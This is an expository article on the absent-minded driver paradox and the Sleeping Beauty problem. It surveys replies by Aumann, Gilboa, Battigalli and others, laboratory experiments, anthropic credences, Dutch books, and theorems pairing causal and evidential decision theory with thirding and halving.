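The conflict remains if the driver can randomise. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then turns off, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. His best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, for example by rolling a die at each exit and turning off if it lands on 1 or 2. Its expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin and 1 for always continuing.

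Now he reaches an exit, and his credence that it is the first is a. If it is the first, a policy of continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If it is the second, the policy is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Its expected value is

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

Setting the slope to zero gives

p = (7a − 3)/6a,

or p = 0 if a is below 3/7. This equals 2/3 only when a = 1, so the driver will want to keep his plan only if he is certain that he has not passed an exit already.

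He has no reason to be certain of that. If he made the trip 300 times, continuing with probability 2/3, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times. Three-fifths of his visits would be to the first exit, so a = 0.6, and the formula gives p = 1/3. He now wants to be twice as likely to turn off as he had planned. He calculates that this change raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he changes his plan this way at the first exit on every trip, he will average 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the 4/3 he would have averaged under the original plan.

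### What to believe at an exit

The driver could also form his beliefs by dividing the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches. Under the plan, a third of trips end at the first exit. The other two-thirds reach both exits, so half of their probability goes to each. His credence in being at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the formula gives a probability of 5/12 for continuing, which still differs from the 2/3 he planned.

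Piccione and Rubinstein preferred the long-run count but took no firm view on which beliefs were right. They noticed that dividing the probability exposes a person to bad bets. A fair coin determines whether a traveller takes a road with one junction or a road with two. All three junctions look alike, and he intends to drive straight on. If he divides the probability, his credence at each junction that he is on the short road is 1/2. He will therefore accept a bet that pays him $1.10 if he is on the short road and costs him $1 if he is not. On the long road he accepts it twice, so he has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. By the long-run count, his credence in the short road is 1/3, so he refuses the bet.

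*Games and Economic Behavior* printed the paper in 1997 with a set of replies, and Piccione and Rubinstein responded to them in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). One reply, by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, was about the trip's value. In the bar, the driver thinks 4/3 is a fair price for the trip. At the first exit, he values the same trip, with the same plan, at 1.6 and would refuse an offer of 4/3 to give it up.

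The long-run count has this effect because it counts a trip once for every exit it reaches. Trips that end at the first exit have a payoff of zero and count once, while all trips with a positive payoff count twice. The average payoff is therefore 1.6 per exit but 4/3 per trip. Grove and Halpern showed that the driver's valuation stays at 4/3 if he instead divides each trip's probability among the exits it reaches.

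But dividing also has a strange consequence. The driver gives probability 1/3 to being at the first exit on a trip that ends there, and 1/3 to being at the first exit on a trip that goes on. If a passenger told him that this was the first exit, he would have to conclude that his chance of continuing was only 50 per cent, although he is about to roll a die that gives him a two-in-three chance of continuing.

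The higher valuation is a poor guide to what he should accept, even if the beliefs behind it are reasonable. If somebody offers him 1.5 at every exit to abandon the trip and he compares this with 1.6, he will refuse each offer and average 4/3. Accepting at the first exit would guarantee him 1.5.

### Choosing only the present act

Aumann, Hart and Perry gave the best-known reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They accepted that the driver reasons differently in the bar and on the road but denied that there was any paradox. They thought that letting him replan the whole trip at an exit assumes a power he lacks, since he can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He also knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit.

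He should therefore take as fixed the probability q that he continues at the other exit, and compare turning off now with continuing now. If q = 2/3, his credence in being at the first exit is 0.6, and the two acts are worth

Turn off: 0.6·0 + 0.4·4 = 1.6

Continue: 0.6·(⅓·4 + ⅔·1) + 0.4·1 = 1.6.

Turning off and continuing are worth the same under the plan, so he has no reason to depart from it. If he continues with probability q at each exit, the long-run count gives him a credence of 1/(1 + q) that he is at the first exit. Turning off is then worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), which are equal only at q = 2/3. If he expects to continue more often than that, he would rather turn off now, and if less often, he would rather go on.

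This calculation was already in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper, which credits conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They also proved that it never gives an agent reason to depart from an ex ante optimal policy. The proof depends on the long-run count. A driver who instead divides probabilities has credence 2/3 in being at the first exit. He values turning off at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he abandons the plan and always drives on. Later work on Sleeping Beauty developed this into a general pairing of beliefs with decision rules.

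A plan can pass the test without being the best one. With payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for passing both, the driver should always continue, which gives him 2. But if he plans to always turn off, he will reason that he must be at the first exit, where turning off gives him 1 and continuing would only lead him to turn off at the second exit for 0. He stays with the worse plan because he cannot change both choices at once. Aumann and colleagues replied that in this kind of case an absent-minded driver has to coordinate his choices before he sets out.

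Piccione and Rubinstein thought this a plausible set of assumptions but not the only one. They asked why a driver who decides to do something different at this exit should regard that as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on. Followers of CDT and EDT have the same disagreement about identical copies choosing in separate rooms.

In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found that the agreement between planning and acting also depends on how the driver's information is arranged. In the standard problem, each exit belongs to only one information set. Board dropped this assumption and constructed a case in which the best plan no longer looks best when the driver has to act. He also showed that a driver with more information can do worse than one with less.

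### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that the problem is not well formulated, because it puts two points on the same path into one information set. He replaced the driver with two agents who share the same payoff. Each is equally likely to be the one who acts at the first exit, neither knows which exit is hers, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither would want to change alone) is for each to continue with probability 2/3. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, credit Bart Lipman with showing that Gilboa and Aumann's group end up doing the same calculation.

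However, two agents can do better than one driver if one always turns off and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who turns off is at the first exit, and they get 0. The other half she is at the second exit, and they get 4. They average 2, well above the driver's 4/3, and neither can gain by changing her choice alone. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that Gilboa had changed the problem. They also doubted that anybody at an exit would think of himself as two people, each equally likely to have been called first.

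*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) defends the formal point, and distinguishes the driver's story from the device used to model it, an information set that he enters twice. According to the paper, the story contains no contradiction and is compatible with classical decision theory, so any difficulty lies in how we model it.

### Whether a plan can be changed on the way

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, studied the problem using an example in which the agent forgets something but never faces the same decision twice. She can stop at once and take 3, or hold 2 and watch a fair coin toss. After seeing the result, she can keep the 2 or risk it on guessing how the coin fell, but by the time she guesses, she has forgotten. A correct guess pays 5 if the coin came up left and 6 if it came up right, and a wrong guess leaves her with nothing.

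Her best plan is to keep the 2 if the coin comes up left and guess "right" if it comes up right. This gives her ½·2 + ½·6 = 4 on average. If the coin comes up left, she notices that she would do better to take the risk and guess "left" for 5. By the standard definition, she then has a reason to abandon her plan.

Battigalli found this hard to accept. When the agent comes to guess, she will remember only her plan, which calls for a guess only after the coin has come up right, so she will guess "right" and lose her 2. An agent who reconsiders should therefore assume that she will follow the original plan at every later point it could have led her to. She can make a new plan only for points that the original plan would never have reached, because arriving at one would show her that something had changed.

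He proved that every optimal plan passes this weaker test. Some inferior plans also pass. In the coin problem, for example, the plan to take the risk after "left", guess "left", and keep the 2 after "right" passes but averages only 3.5.

Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that Battigalli's rule suits a team whose members have trouble communicating, but pointed out that members may be able to pass on orders even when they can't pass on information. An officer in the field may be able to tell the artillery when to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position. Similarly, someone might forget a long report but remember what she decided after reading it.

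Halpern proposed a different restriction in a second, solo paper. His driver may reconsider, but assumes he is at the first exit when he does. Then a = 1, and the formula gives the original 2/3. One possible justification is that a driver who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity. But as Piccione and Rubinstein objected, a driver who is content with his plan would pass the first exit without changing it, so his contentment gives him no reason to think he is there. They were more impressed by the second half of the paper, which explicitly models what the driver knows about his own policy. In their view, Halpern's was the only paper in the collection that tried to do this.

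### The plan that survives replanning

The driver could also insist on his right to replan the whole trip and look for a plan that he would not then want to change. If he has been continuing with probability p, the long-run count gives a = 1/(1 + p). Putting this into the replanning formula gives his revised probability, p′:

p′ = (4 − 3p)/6.

Starting from the plan he made in the bar, his successive revisions are as follows.

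| Current chance of continuing | Credence in first exit | Revised chance of continuing | Average payoff of current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 5/12 | 0.71 | 11/24 | 1.15 |
| 4/9 | 0.69 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The revisions settle where p = (4 − 3p)/6, which gives p = 4/9. The driver then turns off with probability 5/9 and does not want to change this. Piccione and Rubinstein give this answer in their summary of Lipman's contribution, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the driver should "continue" with probability 5/9. This must be a slip, since a driver who continued with probability 5/9 would want to revise that probability to 7/18.

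In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Lipman described the assumption behind this answer. The driver supposes that he will follow whatever policy he picks now, both at this exit and at any later one. This assumption is lopsided, because he lets his present choice settle what he does later but treats what he did earlier as fixed by the old plan. It also lowers his expected payoff from 1.33 to 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless devised a test that only this policy passes. At each exit, a computer program works out the driver's policy and asks him to type Y to follow it or N to switch to a program that has him continue with some other probability p\* from that exit on. If the first program is rational, it seems he should always type Y. But if it gives him the plan he made at the bar, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N looks better to him for every p\* between 0 and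 2/3. Only a driver whose policy is already to turn off with probability 5/9 never sees an advantage in typing N.

### No single answer

In most of the replies, the driver's best choice is still the plan he made in the bar, but the replies rely on incompatible assumptions about what he controls and when he may reconsider. Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that adding such assumptions removes the paradox, but they argued that the standard model of a decision problem does not supply them. The model needs no such additions for an agent with perfect recall, because her best plan remains best at every stage. Since an absentminded agent does need them, Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that decision theory cannot give a definite answer about what he should do.

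If the driver can commit himself in the bar, he should commit to continuing with probability 2/3, which Piccione and Rubinstein called "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They left open how he could arrive at the same policy by reasoning at an exit, and suggested that he might have to give up maximising expected payoff there. Leonard Savage's theory, on which the usual formula for expected payoff rests, requires the possible states of the world to be independent of what the agent does. But the driver reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first, so whether he is there depends on what he does.

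They also objected to how much attention most replies gave to the version with randomising, since some drivers cannot randomise. For those drivers, the plan made at the bar fails even the test of Aumann and colleagues, because a driver who expects to continue at the other exit values turning off at 2 and continuing at 1. Among theorists who do allow randomising, the example has become a standard illustration of its value. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which studies how hard it is to compute good policies for forgetful agents, uses it this way.

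### Drivers in the laboratory

In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* (2000; journal version 2002), Huck and Müller argued that the standard methods of experimental economics could not make somebody forget a decision she had just made, and tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem instead. According to Deck and Sarangi, two people shared every payoff, one deciding at the first exit and the other at the second. Neither knew which exit was hers or whether the other had already decided.

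When the experimenters rematched people at random, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. When the same two people played together repeatedly, one learned to turn off and the other to continue, which gave them a higher average payoff than a single driver can reach. The experiment supports Gilboa's predictions about teams, but it is weaker evidence about a forgetful individual. Deck and Sarangi add that the players were risking somebody else's money as well as their own.

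Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real absentmindedness by overloading people's attention. They approached most of their 54 participants in busy places such as the student union at the University of Arkansas. Each participant made 30 decisions on a handheld computer, with five seconds for each. Every screen showed a road map with three payoffs and a letter that participants could match to earn 10 cents. Each map appeared twice, and the two decisions applied to its first and second exits. In a memory test afterwards, participants correctly classified an average of 7.53 out of 14 maps as seen or new, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

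One map paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end of the road, which are the driver's original payoffs with a dollar added to each. Of the people who decided both times, 65 per cent took the first exit, 14 per cent took the second, and 22 per cent drove to the end. Under the best policy, only a third would have taken the first exit. In a later planning stage, participants made one choice that applied to both exits, so their best choice was to stay on the road for $2. Fifty-four per cent planned to stay but had taken the first exit when deciding one exit at a time. On a similar map the figure was 57 per cent.

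The pattern fits the paradox, but there are two reasons for caution. On a map that paid $2 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $4 for staying on the road, the driver should stay on both when planning and when he reaches an exit, since turning off is worth only $3.50 on average if he is equally likely to be at either exit. Yet 64 per cent of participants took the first exit on this map too, so something other than the paradox was making people turn off. The two stages also offered different options, since participants could choose differently at each exit while driving but not while planning.

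A later experiment in Jena removed this difference by letting its 144 students randomise at both stages. For each map, they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", once when planning and twice when driving. On all ten maps where the paradox could arise, they gave "continue" a lower probability when driving than when planning. The driving probability averaged 69 per cent of the planned one when students forgot because of the number of maps, and 85 per cent when a computer randomly assigned each student's two choices to the two exits, so that memory could not help.

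People therefore tend to revise the plan in the direction Piccione and Rubinstein predicted, rather than keep to it, as Aumann and colleagues thought they should. But they may not do this by weighing the possibilities of being at the first or second exit. The Jena students turned off more often when they guessed they were at the second exit, even in the version where their guess was no better than chance.

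## Bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem, 2000 to 2024

In 2000 the philosopher Adam Elga published a short paper about a forgetful agent with no decision to make. On Sunday, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but she can't tell the awakenings apart. Elga asked what credence she should have, when she wakes up, that the coin landed heads.

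Arnold Zuboff had devised a version of the puzzle in the 1980s, and Piccione and Rubinstein's traveller, who doesn't know whether his road has one junction or two, is in much the same position. Elga asked only what Beauty should believe, but other philosophers soon tried to answer his question by asking which bets she should accept.

### A third or a half

Elga argued that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two days would look exactly alike to her. Her credences in "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must therefore be equal. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin that night, and 1/2 is the right credence for a fair coin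 that nobody has tossed yet. "Heads and Monday" is therefore exactly as likely as "tails and Monday". All three possibilities are equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

He also appealed to frequencies, much as Piccione and Rubinstein had with the driver's long-run count. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of Beauty's awakenings would follow heads.

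David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. Lewis agreed that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely after tails, so on his view she gives credence 1/2 to "heads and Monday" and 1/4 to each of the tails awakenings. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails awakenings, and her credence in heads rises to ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, but it is hard to believe, because if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she will be two-thirds confident that a fair coin is about to land heads.

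Double halfers try to avoid this result by holding that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. They therefore have to give up the usual way of revising credences, which is to drop the excluded possibilities and scale up the rest in proportion. Mikaël Cozic proposed a rule called imaging, which moves the credence in each excluded possibility to the most similar remaining one. The 1/4 that Beauty gave to "tails and Tuesday" then goes to "tails and Monday", which leaves heads and tails equal.

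In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 28 per cent of philosophers who responded favoured one-third and 19 per cent one-half, while roughly half chose neither.

### Two ways to count observers

The two answers follow from general rules for reasoning about one's place in the world, which Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent keeps the ordinary probabilities of worlds, then treats herself as a random observer within the actual world. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails awakenings share the other half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random draw from all possible observers, so she multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers and rescales the results to add up to 1. Tails then counts twice as much as heads because it has two awakenings, which gives the thirder's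 answer of 1/3 for heads.

Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that he and most later writers use "SIA" to mean what Bostrom called SIA combined with SSA. In Bostrom's usage, SIA only shifts credence towards worlds with more observers, and SSA is still needed to locate oneself within each world.

SSA also needs a reference class, the group of observers from which the agent treats herself as a random draw. It gives 1/2 only if Beauty counts nobody except the Beauties who wake up in the experiment. Suppose she also counts eight laboratory assistants. There are then nine observers after heads, one of them in Beauty's position, and ten after tails, two of them in her position. Since she knows that she is in Beauty's position, her credence in heads is

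(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 2/10) = 5/14,

or about 0.36. The more outsiders she counts, the closer she gets to 1/3. SIA gives 1/3 for any reference class that includes every observer who might be in her position.

However, SIA can also make a philosopher almost certain, without looking, that the universe contains a vast number of observers. Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds this unreasonable but considers the arguments for 1/3 in Beauty's case conclusive. He would have her condition on every detail of her present experience, such as the exact pattern of noises outside her room. An experience with those details is about twice as likely to occur if she wakes twice, so she still arrives at about 1/3.

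### The price of a coupon

Suppose that at each awakening a dealer offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She wants to end the experiment with as much money as possible. What is the most she should pay?

On Sunday she can work this out without any self-locating credences. If her policy is to buy at price c, she will lose c after heads, when she buys one worthless coupon, and gain 2(1 − c) after tails, when she buys two good ones. Her expected gain is

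½·2(1 − c) − ½·c = 1 − 3c/2,

which is positive as long as c is below 2/3. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to buy at any price up to 2/3.

When she wakes up, the most she will pay for the coupon depends on her credence in tails and her decision theory. If she follows CDT, she considers only the coupon in front of her, so her highest price equals her credence in tails. If she follows EDT, she takes buying as a sign that she also buys at any other awakening, so at price c she expects to gain 2(1 − c) after tails. She then breaks even when ½·2(1 − c) = ½·c under SSA, and when ⅔·2(1 − c) = ⅓·c under SIA.

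| Highest price for a coupon | SSA (credence in tails 1/2) | SIA (credence in tails 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Two pairings, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, give the price she would choose on Sunday. She buys twice if the coin lands tails, so her calculation has to double the weight of tails relative to heads exactly once. Under CDT with SIA, the doubling comes from her credence in tails. Under EDT with SSA, it comes from the number of coupons she expects to buy. A causal halfer (CDT with SSA) omits the doubling, and an evidential thirder (EDT with SIA) applies it twice.

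### Dutch books on both sides

A dealer can turn either mistake into a Dutch book. A causal halfer values a coupon at £0.50, so at each awakening she will sell one to the dealer for £0.60. On Sunday he also offers her an even bet of £0.70 on tails, which she considers fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −0.70 | +0.70 |
| Coupon sold on Monday | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Coupon sold on Tuesday | no sale | −0.40 |
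| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The book against an evidential thirder works the other way round. She will buy coupons at £0.75, losing £0.75 after heads and gaining £0.50 after tails. If she has also taken an even bet of £0.625 on heads, she loses £0.125 overall however the coin lands.

Christopher Hitchcock published a book of the first kind in 2004, with stakes of 15 on Sunday and 10 at each awakening and a guaranteed loss of 5. He also explained why a simpler book against thirders fails. On Sunday, a dealer sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads. On Monday, he sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on tails, which a thirder should think a fair price. She has paid 35 and will collect 30 either way. But this works only if someone ensures that the second offer comes on Monday and never on Tuesday. A dealer who didn't know the day could sell that ticket twice after tails, and Beauty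 would make a profit of 5. If she knew that the offer came only on Mondays, her credence in tails would fall to 1/2 when she received it, and she would refuse. Hitchcock's test, which his own book passes, was whether the dealer could go through the experiment with her, sleeping and forgetting whenever she does.

Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that a halfer need not bet at even odds. In 2008, Kai Draper and Joel Pust used his point against Hitchcock. An evidential halfer will not sell a coupon for £0.60, because she expects to gain £0.60 after heads and lose £0.80 after tails. Draper and Pust then designed another book that guarantees a loss even for an evidential halfer if she follows Lewis. For example, she might pay £50 on Sunday for a ticket that pays £100 on tails. On Monday the dealer tells her what day it is and offers her a ticket that pays £100 on heads for £60. Her credence in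 heads is now 2/3, so she buys it, and she has paid £110 for two tickets that together pay exactly £100. EDT doesn't prevent this loss, because the Monday offer is made only once. Thirders and double halfers would both refuse the second ticket, because their credence in heads on learning that it is Monday is 1/2.

R. A. Briggs generalised the result in 2010. Suppose a bet pays X₁ per awakening in one world, where Beauty wakes N₁ times, X₂ per awakening in another, where she wakes N₂ times, and so on. If P₁, P₂, … are the ordinary probabilities of those worlds, a causal thirder and an evidential halfer will both accept the bet when

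P₁N₁X₁ + P₂N₂X₂ + … > 0.

The left-hand side is the expected value on Sunday of taking the bet at every awakening. If every bet in a set has a positive expected value on Sunday, the whole set does too, so the set can't lose money in every world. An agent with either pairing is therefore safe from Dutch books if she always has the same information when she wakes up.

### When the awakenings look different

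Michael Titelbaum had proposed a case in 2008 in which that condition fails. In Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die to decide whether Monday's sheet of paper will be red and Tuesday's blue, or the reverse. The friend shows Beauty the day's sheet if she is awake. The coin and the die give four equally likely worlds. If she sees red, she can rule out the world in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Heads is true in only one of the three remaining worlds, so her credence in it should be 1/3. Blue paper has the same effect, so a halfer who reasons like this gives up 1/2 as soon as she sees either colour, even though the colour has nothing to do with the coin.

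She doesn't have to reason like this. If she treats herself as a random awakening within the actual world, as SSA requires, then after tails she has only an even chance of seeing red now. Her credence in heads after seeing red is

¼·1 ÷ (¼·1 + ¼·½ + ¼·½) = ½.

Halfers therefore disagree about how their view applies to other cases, as Conitzer (2015) observes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty updates only by ruling out worlds. In Conitzer's example, she wakes on both days and sees one fair coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, without knowing which coin she is looking at. If she sees heads, the rule eliminates only the world in which both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining worlds, so her credence in a match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens if she sees tails, so she knows beforehand that her credence in a match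 will fall whatever she sees. This is a serious problem for the rule, but not for every halfer, since SSA and SIA both keep her credence in a match at 1/2.

Another 2015 paper, Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a similar set-up to attack EDT instead. Beauty wakes on both days. On Monday, a coin decides whether her room is white or black. On Tuesday, a second coin decides whether it is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, it may be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after a black Monday. SSA and SIA both give each possibility a credence of 1/3, so halfers and thirders agree on these credences.

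The dealer offers her one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in the white or black room on Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Bet in the white or black room on Tuesday | no bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so she accepts it whatever her decision theory. If she follows CDT, she values the bet in the white room at ⅔·9 − ⅓·24 = −2 and refuses it. If she follows EDT, she takes accepting in the white room as evidence that she also accepts in the black one, so she values the bet at ⅔·18 − ⅓·24 = 4 and accepts it in both rooms. Combined with the Sunday bet, this guarantees her a loss of 2.

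The Dutch book depends on the bets in the white and black rooms being identical except for the colour of the walls, so that Beauty can infer from what she does in one room what she would do in the other. In the white room, she counts the money she would make by accepting the bet in the black room. But the black-room bet loses money only if a black Monday precedes a grey Tuesday, and seeing white walls rules that out. She therefore counts the black-room bet's possible gains but not its possible losses, which biases her towards accepting.

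Beauty could avoid the Dutch book by refusing to let a decision in one room affect her beliefs about the other. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, at least if a brain scan has shown her that wall colour doesn't affect her decisions. The Dutch book also works without memory loss. Two women who think alike and share a bank account can take her place, one waking in the white rooms and the other in the black ones.

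This is a strong argument against an agent who updates on the colour of the room and then applies EDT, but it doesn't show which of the two steps is at fault. On Sunday, she would calculate that always accepting the later bet costs her 3 on average, so she would gladly commit to refusing it.

### Whether bets reveal beliefs

If Beauty will pay up to 2/3 for a coupon, she could be a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. Armstrong concludes that we cannot infer her credence or her decision theory from what she does. Dutch books fail to decide between SSA and SIA, and he considers this one of the best reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. These Dutch books assume that Beauty cares about the money she wins or loses at her other awakening.

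James Shaw argued in 2013 that in problems like this one, an agent's credences about where she is may not affect what she should do. This would undermine testing such credences by the choices they lead to. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, builds on Shaw's paper and shows that an agent can choose badly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

In one game, Beauty can press a button at each awakening. After heads, pressing costs her £1. After tails, she receives £3 if she presses on both days and nothing otherwise. If she always presses, she earns ½·3 − ½·1 = £1 on average. But if she follows causal decision theory and expects not to press at her other awakening, she won't press now, because pressing can't win her the £3 and might cost her £1. Changing her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 would not help, because her difficulty is in coordinating her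 choices across the two days.

Conitzer therefore looks separately at additive games, such as the one with the coupons, in which each awakening has its own payoff and the total is their sum. He shows that in these games a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximizes her expected payoff as calculated on Sunday, but a halfer who follows it sometimes does not. He does not conclude from this that the thirder's credence is correct.

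This caution seems right, because the fair price of a coupon depends on how the dealer settles it. Suppose that after tails he picks one of the two days at random and honours only the sale he made on that day. Beauty then makes one effective purchase per experiment, so on Sunday she would set her top price at 1/2. A causal thirder expects to lose c with probability 1/3 and to gain 1 − c with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, so her top price also falls to 1/2, although her credence in tails is still 2/3.

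Some philosophers conclude that Elga's question is ambiguous. Berry Groisman imagined putting one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. The chance that a given toss puts a green ball in the box is 1/2, but after many tosses the chance of drawing a green ball is about 1/3. Groisman takes Beauty's question to be about drawing a ball, but a halfer can accept both figures and take the question to be about putting one in.

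### Why the best policy survives

The pattern in the coupon prices follows from a general theorem, whichever credence is correct. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that, for a very general class of problems with imperfect recall, an agent following an ex ante optimal policy never has a reason to deviate if she combines CDT with thirding or EDT with halving. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this for CDT with thirding. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates and reproves the theorem, which uses versions of thirding and halving that apply to any information set.

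Under generalised thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein called "consistency", an agent's credence that she is at a given decision point is its long-run share of visits to the information set. This is the probability of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to the set. Generalised double halving, which they called "z-consistency", assigns credences to complete courses of events. Each course that passes through the information set gets its probability under her policy, divided by the probability of reaching the set at least once. In Beauty's case, thirding gives a credence in heads of 1/3 and double halving gives 1/2. Double halving still gives 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, because she is certain to reach Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails.

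The proof for EDT with generalised double halving is short. The agent's choice at an information set doesn't affect whether she reaches it, so the probability she divides by is the same for every option. Her choice also doesn't affect courses of events that never reach the set. The option that looks best to her when she arrives therefore also has the highest expected payoff in advance, holding her behaviour everywhere else fixed. If her policy was already the best one, changing her choice at that set can't improve it.

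The proof for CDT with generalised thirding is more surprising, because this agent considers changing only one action, even though she will act the same way at all the points she can't tell apart. Let U be a policy's expected payoff, calculated in advance, and let x be the probability that the policy takes action a at some information set. For each way events could turn out, we multiply the payoff by the probabilities of the choices and chance events that lead to it. U is the sum of these products, so it is a polynomial in probabilities such as x.

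Now increase x very slightly. By the product rule of calculus, the effect on U is a sum with one term for each visit to the information set. In each term, the agent takes action a on that visit and follows her old policy on every other visit. This is exactly the kind of change that CDT considers. If h₁, h₂, … are the decision points in the set, P(h) is the probability of reaching h, and V(a|h) is the expected payoff from taking a at h and then returning to the policy, then

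∂U/∂x = P(h₁)V(a|h₁) + P(h₂)V(a|h₂) + …

Let F be the expected number of visits to the set. Dividing each P(h) by F turns it into the credence that generalised thirding gives to being at h, so

∂U/∂x = F × (the causal expected payoff of a under generalised thirding).

The coupons provide a check. If Beauty buys with probability x, her expected gain, calculated on Sunday, is (1 − 3c/2)x. Dividing the slope, 1 − 3c/2, by the 3/2 awakenings she expects gives 2/3 − c, the value a causal thirder puts on one coupon. The absentminded driver's formula works the same way and gives 1.6 for both of his options, matching what he calculated at the exit.

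The theorem follows from this identity. Suppose an agent following some policy sometimes takes action a, but CDT with generalised thirding favours action b. Then U rises faster with the probability of b than with that of a. Moving a little probability from a to b would therefore improve the policy, so the policy is not optimal.

### Policies that pass without being best

The converse fails, because a derivative describes only very small changes. If Beauty presses the button in the coordination game with probability p, her expected payoff is

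½·3p² − ½·p.

At p = 0 the slope is −½, so a causal thirder who never presses has no reason to start. The gain from pressing at both tails awakenings is in the p² term, which contributes nothing to the slope at zero. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the policies that pass the causal test as first-order optima. These policies can do much worse than the best policy, and for some, even a nearby policy does better.

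An evidential agent with generalised double halving compares p = 0 directly with p = 1 and presses. In general, every policy that passes her test also passes the causal one, but some policies pass only the causal one. Her test can still pass a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose the researchers always wake Beauty in a red room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. She receives £2 if she presses a button in both rooms, £1 if she presses in neither, and nothing if she presses in only one. Never pressing passes, because changing what she does in one room would cost her £1.

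This last result depends on how the theorem defines EDT. When the agent considers a different action, she assumes that she would also take it wherever she has exactly the same information, but that her behaviour in all other situations would stay the same. Such an agent would avoid the book with the white and black rooms, because she doesn't treat her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other. But Conitzer called this way of avoiding the book unreasonable. The theorem is therefore of little help to an evidential agent who thinks that her choices are evidence about what she does in similar but distinguishable situations.

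### Predictors as further awakenings

The theorem covers agents whose choices are linked only because they are exact copies or the same forgetful person. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is instead linked to a prediction of it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a follower of CDT could do well in that problem by allowing that she might be part of the prediction.

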